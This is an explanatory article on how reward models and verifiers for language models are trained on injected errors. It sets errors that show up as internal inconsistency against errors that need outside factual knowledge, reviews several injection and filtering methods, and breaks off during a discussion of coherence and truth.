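# Errors exposed by internal inconsistency and errors that need outside knowledge in training reward models and verifiers

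## Errors visible inside a response and errors that need outside knowledge

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it further on scores. The model writes a response to a prompt, something rates the response, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and a model that supplies the score is a *reward model*. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a review of hallucination, meaning fluent but false or unsupported text, describes the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm tunes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

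A *verifier* has the narrower job of judging whether a response, or one step of it, is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary programs and others are trained models, and either can supply a reward. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, describe the two usual designs for trained verifiers in mathematics. An outcome reward model, which they trace to work by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, reads a whole solution and returns one number *r* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a correct solution and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, training minimises the cross-entropy −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)], which is near zero when *r* is close to *y* and grows without bound as *r* approaches 1 − *y*. A process reward model, which they trace to Lightman and colleagues in 2023, returns such a number for every step, so it can identify the step where a solution went wrong. Its training loss is the sum of the losses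 over the steps. Training it requires a label for each step, and human labels of that sort are expensive.

Both designs need wrong solutions as training data. A wrong solution that rambles or breaks off halfway is of little use, because a verifier can learn to reject it by its appearance alone. Researchers therefore want *hard negatives*, which are wrong responses that closely resemble correct ones. One way to get them is *error injection*, which means inserting a mistake into a correct response. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, a problem with the correct steps so far and instructed it to write the next step with an error of a chosen type. Labeling the error takes almost no extra work, because whoever asked for it knows where it should be.

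A verifier trained on such pairs might learn *consistency checking*, scoring a response by whether its parts agree with one another and with the prompt. Or it might learn *truth-tracking*, scoring a response by whether its claims are true, even when a false version would be equally consistent. The two methods give the same result on many injected errors, but only truth-tracking catches an error that is consistent with the prompt and the rest of the response.

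### A gross of pencils

Suppose the prompt is "A teacher shares a gross of pencils equally among 12 pupils. How many does each pupil get?" A gross is 144.

| Solution | Size of a gross | Division | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 144 | 144/12 = 12 | 12 each |
| With an inconsistency error | 144 | 144/12 = 14 | 14 each |
| With an outside-knowledge error | 120 | 120/12 = 10 | 10 each |

A reader who doesn't know the word "gross" can still catch the answer of 14, because 14 × 12 is 168, but can't catch the answer of 10. In that solution the division is right, the conclusion follows, and nothing in the prompt gives the size of a gross. The figure of 120 is also plausible, since it is ten dozen, a quantity traditionally called a "small gross". A verifier that only compared the lines with one another would have no basis for scoring this solution below the correct one.

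An *inconsistency error* is an error that someone can find using only the prompt, the response and the rules of arithmetic and logic. An *outside-knowledge error* is a false statement that is consistent with the prompt and the rest of the response, so only someone who knows the fact can find it. An editor who inserts a false fact can easily break that consistency, for example by changing 144 to 120 in the opening line but leaving "144/12 = 12" below it. The false fact stays hidden only if the editor also rewrites the later lines to agree with it, which is called a *propagated* injection.

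### Contradiction, bad arithmetic and false facts

A response can be inconsistent with its prompt, as when a solution divides the pencils among 15 pupils although the prompt mentions 12, or with itself, as when it calculates 12 pencils each and then reports 10. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey of hallucination, defines this kind of error by contradictory propositions within the response, regardless of whether they are true or the response follows its instructions. Its example is a response that introduces an account of Joe Biden's record in office and then credits him with a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term. Even this example requires some background knowledge, since a reader must know that the two men were not president at the same time.

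The other form breaks a rule of arithmetic or logic. "144/12 = 14" need not contradict any other sentence in the solution, because no other sentence has to state the right quotient. Published taxonomies classify such mistakes differently. Li and colleagues put calculation errors under "extrinsic" hallucination because external information or tools should be able to verify them. Huang and colleagues describe a model that correctly reduces 2*x* + 3 = 11 to 2*x* = 8 and then divides 8 by 2 to get 3, and they call this a logical inconsistency, a kind of internal contradiction. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also lists wrong arithmetic in a worked solution among logical inconsistencies.

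Bad arithmetic belongs with the inconsistency errors because the text already determines the answer, even when a particular verifier lacks the computing skill to work it out unaided. There is some reason to file it under "extrinsic", since a calculator is not part of the response, but a calculator adds no information about the world. The figures 144 and 12 and the division sign already fix the quotient, and the tool only saves effort. A dictionary entry for "gross" does add information, because no amount of careful work on the prompt and the response would yield its contents.

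Two theoretical papers on why language models produce falsehoods make a similar distinction. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) separates "arbitrary" facts, whose truth a model cannot work out from its training data, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of error. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word, which has one D, was in the prompt. Asked for Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the same model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Better processing of the prompt would have corrected the letter count but not the birthday. Similarly, a verifier that has learned to divide can check a quotient it has never seen, but learning a thousand birthdays does not help it judge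 another one.

Under the definitions above, a checker may use only the prompt, the response, arithmetic and logic. The size of an unusual unit such as a gross is not on that list, so catching a solution that uses 120 takes outside knowledge. One could object that the size of a gross is part of the word's meaning, which would make the solution inconsistent with the prompt. The objection has some force, because reading any prompt takes knowledge of words, as reading the Biden example takes knowledge of presidencies, and no sharp line divides knowing a language from knowing facts. Kalai's birthday is a clearer example than the pencils, because no reading of the prompt's words supplies the date.

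### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

The older terms for this distinction, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, come from research on summarization, where there is always a source document to check against. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators mark every unsupported span in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Intrinsic spans misrepresented material from the article, while extrinsic spans added information that a reader could not infer from it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the tighter definitions that most later authors cite, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. For example, if an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019,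 a summary that dates it to 2021 is intrinsic. A summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic if the article doesn't mention them.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One article in the set assembled by Maynez and colleagues described a candidate's selection for the London mayoral election without giving the year. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both added "2016", which was correct but counted as an extrinsic hallucination in each. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 76.9 per cent of the journalists' summaries, and most of these cases were extrinsic. The researchers presumed the journalists' summaries to be factual and checked only the machine summaries for truth, using Wikipedia and web search. They found that over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations in the machine summaries, which came from 2020 systems,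 were erroneous. An intrinsic hallucination can also be true under their definition. If an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them, a summary that said "President Obama" would be true but would count as an intrinsic hallucination.

The pencil problem has no source document, but the prompt can serve as one. The prompt does not give the size of a gross, so "a gross is 120" and "a gross is 144" are both extrinsic by the definition of Ji and colleagues. A checker that treated all extrinsic statements alike would either flag both the correct solution and the incorrect one or pass both.

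A second pair of terms, *faithfulness* and *factuality*, raises the same difficulty. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as consistency with the provided source and factuality as being based on fact. Some authors treat the source as the fact, which makes the two words synonyms, but Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in measuring factuality against world knowledge. Under these definitions, an answer can meet one standard and fail the other. If the pencil prompt also says "for this exercise, take a gross to be 120", the answer of 10 becomes faithful, while a solution that uses 144 agrees with ordinary usage but disobeys the prompt. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives another example, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model's answer, Paris,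 is factual but unfaithful.

Which of the two answers should score higher depends on a choice someone must make before scoring. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every definition in use contains such a choice, usually unstated. An evaluation, they say, needs a *reference world*, which fixes what is true; a *view*, which fixes how much of that world the model can observe; and a *conflict policy*, which fixes which source takes precedence when two disagree. Given these, each claim in a response is true, false or unknown, and a response contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call the reply a hallucination and a researcher on open-domain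 questions might not, because they have different reference worlds in mind.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition closest to the distinction between inconsistency errors and outside-knowledge errors. It counts a hallucination as intrinsic if someone can detect it from the input and output alone, and as extrinsic if detection takes additional information such as world knowledge. For the experiments, it treats an output as a hallucination if the input does not entail it. Given the input "it is cold and wet", the paraphrase "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination, but "it is cold" is not. Each item paired a good paraphrase or translation with one that contained an error, often a small substitution of a number, name or date, and the model had to pick out the bad one.

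If such errors need no outside facts, a model with modest factual knowledge should detect them well. On 119 English paraphrase items, an inexpensive classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another reached an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B averaged 0.86 over six wordings of the question and beat the classifier on three of them. In translation, which requires knowledge of two languages, the large models did better than the classifier in most directions. The test sets are small, and people had built most of the errors to be detectable from the input.

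Researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary since. Bang and colleagues keep the word "extrinsic" but define it relative to the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although that answer was false by late 2024. They reserve "factuality" for correctness against an authority outside the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this distinction, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still treats factuality errors as one of the two main types of hallucination. A claim that a verifier "detects extrinsic hallucinations" could therefore mean that it detects additions to a document, departures from a training corpus, falsehoods about the world or, in the usage of Li and colleagues,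 arithmetic errors.

### Where the missing fact may lie

Whether a statement fits its surroundings depends on the text, but whether a verifier can catch a false statement that fits depends on what the verifier can observe or recall. Knowledge is therefore "outside" relative to a particular verifier. Liu and colleagues define the view for the model that writes the response, but the idea also applies to the model that checks it, so one checker may easily catch a false sentence that another cannot.

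The verifier may already have the needed fact stored in its weights. Facts that a model can recall without looking anything up are its *parametric knowledge*, and a large language model almost certainly knows the size of a gross. Even so, the verifier's score may not depend on that fact. Li and colleagues built their verifiers by replacing an existing language model's output layer, which predicts words, with a small network that predicts whether a step contains an error. The verifier keeps most of the original model's knowledge, but the new layer learns only what lowers its loss on the training examples. If signs of inconsistency are enough for that, nothing in the design makes it use the stored fact as well.

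The fact may also be in a document that someone can retrieve. If the verifier is given a dictionary entry for "gross", the claim "a gross is 120" contradicts a text in its input. Retrieval turns a conflict with the world into a conflict between two texts, which a pure consistency checker can find. The verdict then depends on whether the document is correct. A checker that relied on the report of the Olympics on Mars would mark Paris as an error. Retrieval can also correct errors in the verifier's weights. A verifier with the same cut-off date as the model that answered Tokyo might well have approved the answer, and a recent news page would expose the mistake.

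Finally, the fact may be in neither the verifier's weights nor any document it can retrieve. Kalai and colleagues show why the weights will have gaps even after training on text without errors. They argue that when facts follow no pattern, a model that has only been pretrained should get wrong at least the share of them that appears exactly once in its data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, for example, it should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. The bound concerns models that generate text, but many trained verifiers are initialized from such models and probably inherit the gaps. Retrieval will not help if no page records the birthday.

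Invented things raise a related problem because a search for them returns nothing, as it also would for a true but obscure fact. Huang and colleagues cite a response that blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. No reference work has an entry refuting its existence. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, a claim that no one can evaluate should be labeled unknown, but a verifier that returns a single number between 0 and 1 has no separate value for that. It must still score the claim, and without facts to check against, the score can reflect only how the claim reads and how well it fits the surrounding text.

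## How errors are injected and which kind each method leaves behind

Whether a verifier's training data contain errors that need outside knowledge to detect depends on how the wrong examples were made. Every injection method edits a correct response, and most then check the edit. The result is a wrong response with an error at a known position. The kind of error depends partly on which statement the editor changed and partly on what happened to the text after it.

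### Carrying a false figure forward

In the pencil solution, the same false figure can leave either kind of error, depending on how far the editor carries it.

| What the editor changes | Size of a gross | Division | Answer | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 | 144/12 = 12 | 12 each | No error |
| The opening line only | 120 | 144/12 = 12 | 12 each | 120 conflicts with 144 |
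| The opening line and the dividend | 120 | 120/12 = 12 | 12 each | The division is wrong |
| Every line | 120 | 120/12 = 10 | 10 each | Only the real size of a gross |
| The quotient and the answer | 144 | 144/12 = 14 | 14 each | The division is wrong |

An unpropagated injection changes only the opening line, so the false fact conflicts with a later step and becomes an inconsistency error. A reader who doesn't know the word "gross" can't tell which of the two figures is false, but a verifier that only has to reject the solution doesn't need to. If the injection also changes the dividend, the conflict moves into the arithmetic. The error needs outside knowledge to detect only when the change is carried through every later step.

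Propagation does not hide every error. In the last row, the editor has carried the false quotient of 14 into the answer, but anyone can find the error by redoing the division. An injected error therefore takes outside knowledge to detect only if the rest of the text neither determines the edited detail nor contradicts the new version.

### Swaps by rule

A short program can inject an error into a correct sentence by replacing a name or number or negating a verb. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) used such rules to train a checker for summaries because no labeled data existed for that task. Paraphrased sentences were labeled "correct", and sentences with a swapped name, pronoun or number, or with a negation, were labeled "incorrect". In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", using a name from the same source document.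 The swap is an inconsistency error for this checker because it reads the document along with the sentence, although this particular swap looks odd even without the document.

*BioNLI* (2022) is a biomedical dataset that pairs conclusions with the sentences supporting them. One of its rules for creating errors replaces a name in the conclusion with another name from the supporting text, and another rule uses a name that appears nowhere in that text. A verifier can detect both kinds of swap by comparing the conclusion with the supporting text. If it saw only the altered conclusion, detecting either kind could require outside knowledge.

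An error injected into a standalone sentence can't conflict with later lines that the editor forgot to change. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved passages, uses a rule to turn "the Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" into a sentence that places it in Madrid, Spain. The rule changes both the city and the country, so the new sentence is internally consistent. Only outside knowledge exposes the error, unless another retrieved passage still mentions Paris.

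Many of the evidence sentences in that study contained no number to swap and no name in the substitution table, so the researchers recorded how many edits the program applied as well as how many they requested. An applied edit can still leave a sentence true. *PlainQAFact* (2025) gives a language model five swapping rules for biomedical sentences, one of which replaces a word with a more general term, such as "dog" with "animal". A true sentence about a dog usually stays true after that change, so a pipeline that labeled every altered sentence false would mislabel some. Negation can also reveal the label through the word "not". For *HoVer* (2020), a set of claims for fact-checking, people negated claims, and the researchers kept a subset of the two-document claims in which 60 per cent contained no explicit negation word.

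Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, applied rules of this sort to reasoning steps. Their verifier read a problem and the steps so far, and scored whether the next step followed. One problem says that Randy spent $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream, and it asks how much he had at first. The correct next step is "Randy has 5*4=20 dollars left after buying lunch". Zhu and colleagues made three wrong versions of each such step:

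- They replaced a number on the left of the equation, which here gave "10*4=40". The multiplication is right, but 10 was the price of the lunch.
- They moved a later step forward, here the final sum 20+10=30, before any line had established the 20.
- They pasted in a step from an unrelated problem, here one about black cookies.

Training pushed the correct step's score above the scores of all three flawed steps. A reader can find each error from the problem and the steps so far. The step that comes too early is a true statement, since Randy did start with $30. A number swap could leave an error that needs outside knowledge only if the correct step used a constant that the problem omits, such as the number of days in a week, and the procedure did not select for such steps.

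Rules can imitate natural errors well when few errors are possible. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a test on 100 multiplications in which a model had made a calculation error. The researchers drew 10,000 synthetic errors at the same point in each solution, and these included nearly all of the model's real errors. Such coverage seems less likely for birthdays or place names, because a substitution table contains only the alternatives its author thought of.

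### Asking a language model for an error

A language model can make edits that are not listed in any table. It is given a correct response and an instruction that names a type of error, and it rewrites the response or, as in the work of Li and colleagues, one step. Unless the instruction says how to handle the lines after the error, the model may carry the error into them or copy them unchanged.

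In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite correct answers in this way, then trained a policy to avoid the rewritten answers. They used three types of error: "correctness" errors, including wrong facts and calculations; "logic" errors, including contradictions and unsupported conclusions; and "hallucination" errors, which were fabrications. These labels don't separate errors that need outside knowledge from errors exposed by internal inconsistency. For example, "a gross is 120" and "144/12 = 14" could both count as correctness errors.

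The pipeline had no filter for failed edits. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checked for each type of error and found hallucinations in 47,069 rewritten answers and 6,515 original ones. It had a reference answer for comparison, so the count shows that the edits introduced errors, but not that a reader could spot them from the altered text alone. Answers with injected hallucinations were also often noticeably shorter. This is an *injection artefact*, a trace of the editing that marks a response as altered whether or not it is false.

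Some researchers avoid the question of propagation by ending the text at the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5 a question and its correct answer, and told it to reason naturally, make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible calculation and stop there. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a similar method, in which researchers put exactly one error in the first step, such as a flipped sign or a misapplied rule, and the policy writes the rest. Both methods produce inconsistency errors because they ask for mistakes of calculation or reasoning. An instruction to stop after a false premise would more often produce errors that need outside knowledge to detect, since no later line could contradict the premise.

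In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the injecting model a much finer list of errors. They studied autoformalization, the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. They started with 17,825 statements, each paired with a correct translation. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each translation with 28 error categories, including misused quantifiers and missing conditions on a variable. For every category that applied, it wrote a wrong translation and recorded where the error was, which produced about 70,000 candidates.

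The Lean compiler then rejected malformed candidates, leaving 56,673. A separate run of Claude Sonnet 4 compared each remaining candidate with the original translation and assigned a category from scratch, and 52,521 passed. In a manual check of 200 samples, 98 per cent had the right label.

All of these are inconsistency errors, because the verifier's input contains both the original statement and the faulty translation. Finding one may still take knowledge of Lean's rules, which are much like rules of arithmetic. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Whether the theorem is true doesn't matter, because even a false theorem can be translated faithfully.

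Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, FormalRx-8B, on the data. On held-out injected errors, it reached an F1 score of 0.881 at judging whether a translation matched, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.880, and it was far better at naming the error category (0.709 against 0.475). On the natural errors in ConsistencyCheck, its F1 was only 0.596. Part of the drop may reflect the mix of examples, because about three-quarters of the training pairs were mismatched, compared with about a third of the pairs in ConsistencyCheck. The base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.833 on the injected errors and 0.565 on the natural ones, so the training helped a little on both. GPT-5-mini scored about the same as FormalRx-8B on the injected errors (0.877) but much higher on the natural ones (0.740).

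### Symbolic injection with recomputation

With swaps and instructions, the later text may or may not agree with the error. When the reasoning is symbolic, a program can recompute every later line. Chi and Wang (2026) based their injection method on this recomputation in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*.

In their set-up a solution is a chain of steps *s*₁, …, *s*_T, and each step consists of supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion. The *prefix state* *P*_t contains the initial facts together with what the steps before *s*_t have added. A step *s*_t is *prefix-valid* if its conclusion is derivable from *P*_t under the rules. Each training example pairs a correct chain with a corrupted one. The two chains agree up to some step *k*, where the corrupted chain takes a step that is not prefix-valid and continues from there. The procedure works as follows:

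1. Starting from a target conclusion, the program works backwards to build a correct chain, and a symbolic prover confirms that each step is derivable.
2. The program selects a step *k* and an error that suits the rule in use there, which Chi and Wang call *template-aware* injection. A rule of the form "exactly one of A and B" can, for example, become "both or neither".
3. It adds the corrupted conclusion to the state and recomputes all later steps from it.
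4. The prover tests whether the corrupted conclusion is derivable from the original prefix. If it is, the program discards the example.

In an invented example, exactly one of lamps A and B is on, exactly one of lamps B and C is on, and A is on, so B is off and C is on. If the program wrongly treats the first rule as "both or neither", it concludes that B is on, and the recomputed next step is that C is off. That next step follows correctly from a wrong premise, just as "120/12 = 10" does.

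The lamp error has spread through the rest of the chain, but anyone can find it from the rules at the top. The same is true of all of Chi and Wang's errors. The translated versions are about made-up characters, and the problem supplies every premise, so a reader can check them without knowing any facts about the world. An error can therefore spread through the whole chain and still be detectable without outside knowledge.

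About a fifth of the 20,000 training examples have structural errors, such as circular reasoning or using a fact before any step has established it. In one worked example, the corrupted chain skips a necessary step but reaches the same conclusions as the correct chain, so none of them is false. The derivability test would not detect these errors, so the program checks the direction of the rule or the order of the steps instead.

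The derivability test would not work on the pencil problem either. A prover could derive neither "a gross is 120" nor "a gross is 144" from the prompt, so the true opening line would fail the test along with the false one. To make outside-knowledge errors with this method, someone would have to leave a fact out of the prompt, insert a false value for it, recompute, and confirm in a reference work that the value was false.

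Chi and Wang label the corrupted step and every step after it as wrong, so "C is off" counts as an error even though it follows from the line before. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that later steps inherit an error, so their individual correctness is ill-defined and the label applies to the whole solution up to that point. A verifier that compared each step only with the previous one would reject the step about B, where the rule is visibly broken, but accept the step about C.

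In the last stage, a model translates both chains into ordinary English, using the same names, background story and vocabulary for each. Chi and Wang told the model to avoid words such as "mistake" and "unsupported" that would reveal the label.

They then used the data to train process reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested these on seven logical reasoning benchmarks using Best-of-8 selection, in which the original model writes eight solutions to each problem, the reward model scores each solution by its weakest step, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. Using the reward model instead of the original model as the scorer raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen. The best rival scorers reached 0.575 for Llama and 0.610 for Qwen, so the lead for Qwen is slight. The comparison with simple majority voting is less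 clear. Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for voting among the Llama solutions, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of their reward model.

On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, the Llama reward model's F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. Training on abstract logic evidently helped with mathematics, though 19.2 is still low.

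Chi and Wang tested five general-purpose models on 100 of their own corrupted chains, each seven to ten steps long. Gemini-3.1 judged 94.1 per cent of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5 per cent of chains. GPT-5 scored 86.6 and 57.5 per cent. They conclude that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but the results don't establish this, because locating the first error requires a run of correct judgements. A model that judged each step independently with 94.1 per cent accuracy would get five in a row right only about 74 per cent of the time.

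### What the quality check lets through

Injection often fails, so many pipelines keep an error only if a checker confirms it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, inserts errors into copies of real scientific papers and retries any edit that fails a mechanical validator. Some check is hard to avoid, but it changes the mix of errors. Suppose a pipeline injects 50 inconsistency errors and 50 outside-knowledge errors, and a model that reads only the altered responses confirms 90 per cent of the inconsistency errors and 40 per cent of the outside-knowledge errors. The finished data then contain 45 inconsistency errors and 20 outside-knowledge errors, so the share of inconsistency errors has risen from 50 to 69 per cent.

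*Deductive Beam Search* has a weakness in its second training stage because it relies on the verifier's score alone to choose new negative examples. Zhu and colleagues had Llama2-7b write ten possible next steps for each problem, ranked them with the verifier from the first stage, and used the step with the sharpest fall in score as a new hard negative. These steps had no injected errors, but the verifier used to select them had been trained on number swaps and misplaced steps. A step with a plausible false fact would probably have scored well and not been selected. An unusual but correct step might have scored badly and been labeled as wrong.

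Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, also selected natural errors, partly with an "absurdity" score. The score gives a weight of 0.35 to contradictions and conclusions that do not follow, 0.30 to missing or redundant steps, 0.20 to steps out of order and 0.15 to drift in meaning, but none to wrong calculations or wrong final answers. The pencil solution that uses 120 throughout has the same steps in the same order as the correct solution, so it would probably get a low absurdity score. A separate "wrongness" score does count the final answer, but the selection favoured solutions with high absurdity or specific structural and logical faults.

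Training results can also lead developers to favor recognizable errors. Rao and colleagues compared four levels of injected error and got the best average performance, 68.5, from "major" errors, against 66.4 from minor ones and 64.3 without the training. They concluded that wrong examples need recognizable errors. But their levels differed mainly in how many errors an answer contained, so the comparison does not show that a single well-hidden error would train a model badly.

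How much a filter skews the data depends on what the checker can see. In *FormalRx*, the second run of Claude Sonnet 4 received both the original translation and the altered one, so it could compare the two even when the edit was well hidden. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the judge compares a rejected response with the preferred one when a question asks for a single fact. When the question asks about a character's motives or the causes of an event, the judge also receives the source document, because the two responses may give different reasons and only the document can show whether the rejected one is wrong.

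A known final answer can also be used to check injected errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to turn correct steps into wrong ones, then had the solver that wrote the original solution finish it several times from each version. It kept a pair only if at least 75 per cent of the attempts from the correct step succeeded and none from the altered step did. A solver that accepted "a gross is 120" would answer 10 every time instead of the correct 12, so the error would pass the filter without anyone looking up the word. If the solver recovered even once, whether by recalling that a gross is 144 or by redoing a division, the filter would discard the example. It therefore removes some of the easiest errors, which a judge reading the text would keep.

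Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) select against visible errors more directly in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Their error-writing model gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. A program checks whether a step is wrong by comparing its numbers, nouns and order of operations with a reference solution, so a changed fact can count as an error even if nothing in the text exposes it. However, the problems come from the MATH dataset, and competition mathematics probably has few outside facts to change.

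People can also supply the missing knowledge, though this limits the dataset's size and scope. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) instructed a language model to put hard-to-notice false premises in ordinary requests. Reviewers then checked that every premise contained an objectively false and verifiable claim and that the accompanying explanation identified the error correctly. The resulting set has 300 premises, compared with more than 50,000 errors in *FormalRx*. It also excludes any falsehood that a reviewer could not verify, such as a wrong birthday for someone whose real birthday is not in any available record.

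## What consistency can and cannot show about truth

If two statements contradict each other, a reader can tell that at least one is false without knowing the subject. Suppose a response says that a bridge opened in 1931 and, two paragraphs later, that it opened in 1932. Nothing in the response shows which date is wrong, and both may be. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a reader who didn't know the birthday could have worked out that at least two were wrong, but not that all three were.

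A verifier that only has to reject a response can stop at the contradiction. A process reward model has to score each step, and the contradiction alone gives it no reason to mark down the line with 1931 rather than the line with 1932. The contradiction also doesn't count against the rest of the response, so if there are fifty claims in all, forty-nine may be true.

The absence of a contradiction does not prove a claim about a contingent fact (one that could have been otherwise), such as the year a bridge opened. In arithmetic, however, a perfect consistency checker would also judge every equation correctly. A verifier's good scores on arithmetic are therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge dates.

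### Two worlds with the same text

Two rival responses might say "The bridge opened in 1931 and turned 40 in 1971" and "The bridge opened in 1932 and turned 40 in 1972". Neither response's text depends on whether the bridge actually opened in 1931 or 1932. A checker that has only the text and the rules of arithmetic and logic therefore gets the same input in either case and must return the same scores.

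If it prefers the 1931 response, it is right in one world and wrong in the other, and the same is true if it prefers the 1932 response. If it scores them equally, it has to guess. When the two worlds are equally likely, its expected accuracy is 50 per cent under any rule, and reading the text more carefully would not raise that accuracy.

The argument does not rule out that a verifier could track the truth using facts stored in its weights. If the bridge had opened in 1932, most documents in the training data would presumably have given that year, and the verifier might have scored the two responses differently. But if the date appears nowhere in the training data, the weights would be the same whichever year the bridge opened, and the argument applies in full.

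It also compares worlds in which the wording is identical. In practice, writers who are unsure of a date often hedge or leave it out, so wording can be some evidence of truth. A verifier could learn to use that evidence, but it would be judging how confident the writer sounded and would accept confident falsehoods.

### The score of a perfect consistency checker

Suppose a test pairs each right response with a wrong one, and the verifier has to pick the right one. A share *q* of the wrong responses contain an inconsistency, and the right responses never do. The verifier finds every inconsistency but knows no facts. It picks correctly whenever the wrong response contains an inconsistency, and in the other 1 − *q* of pairs it guesses and is right half the time:

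accuracy = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2

If 60 per cent of the injected errors in a test set are inconsistency errors, this verifier scores 80 per cent. If only 10 per cent of a policy's natural errors are inconsistency errors, the same verifier scores 55 per cent on those, barely better than chance. The score falls only because the mix of errors is different. These values of *q* are invented, but the gap would appear wherever inconsistency errors make up a larger share of the injected errors than of the policy's natural ones.

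Filtering can widen this gap. In the earlier example, the pipeline's check on its injected errors raised the share of inconsistency errors from 50 to 69 per cent. That change alone would raise this verifier's score from 75 to 85 per cent.

Many systems use a verifier to choose among several responses, and there a lack of factual knowledge reduces accuracy more. If exactly one of eight responses is right and each of the seven wrong ones independently has a chance *q* of containing an inconsistency, the verifier discards the inconsistent ones and picks at random from the rest. Its chance of picking the right response is (1 − *q*⁸)/(8(1 − *q*)).

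| Share *q* of wrong responses with an inconsistency | Accuracy with one right and one wrong | Accuracy with one right and seven wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 71% |

By the same formula, a pairwise accuracy of 80 per cent is evidence of factual knowledge only if *q* is below 0.6, so we can learn little about factual knowledge from the score without an estimate of *q*. One way to estimate *q* would be to give the wrong responses to careful readers without reference works and count how many errors they find.

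Real data will not fit the assumptions exactly. Right responses sometimes contain a slip that doesn't affect the answer. If a share *p* of them do, independently of the wrong responses, the accuracy falls to (1 + *q* − *p*)/2. Real verifiers also don't choose at random when they find no inconsistency. One that picks the more familiar statement will probably do better than chance on most facts but worse on popular misconceptions.

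### When agreement is evidence

Detectives and historians treat agreement between sources as evidence, often rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes the claim that coherence with other beliefs justifies a belief from the claim that belonging to a coherent system makes a proposition true. Modern coherentists typically defend only the first. Whether coherent beliefs are also likely to be true depends on where they came from.

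*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses this using witnesses and suspects, and a version with numbers shows what agreement requires. There are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the culprit with probability *r* and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. With *r* = 0.5, one witness raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 10 to 50 per cent. If two witnesses name the same person independently, the probability is

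*r*² / (*r*² + (1 − *r*)²/9) = 90 per cent.

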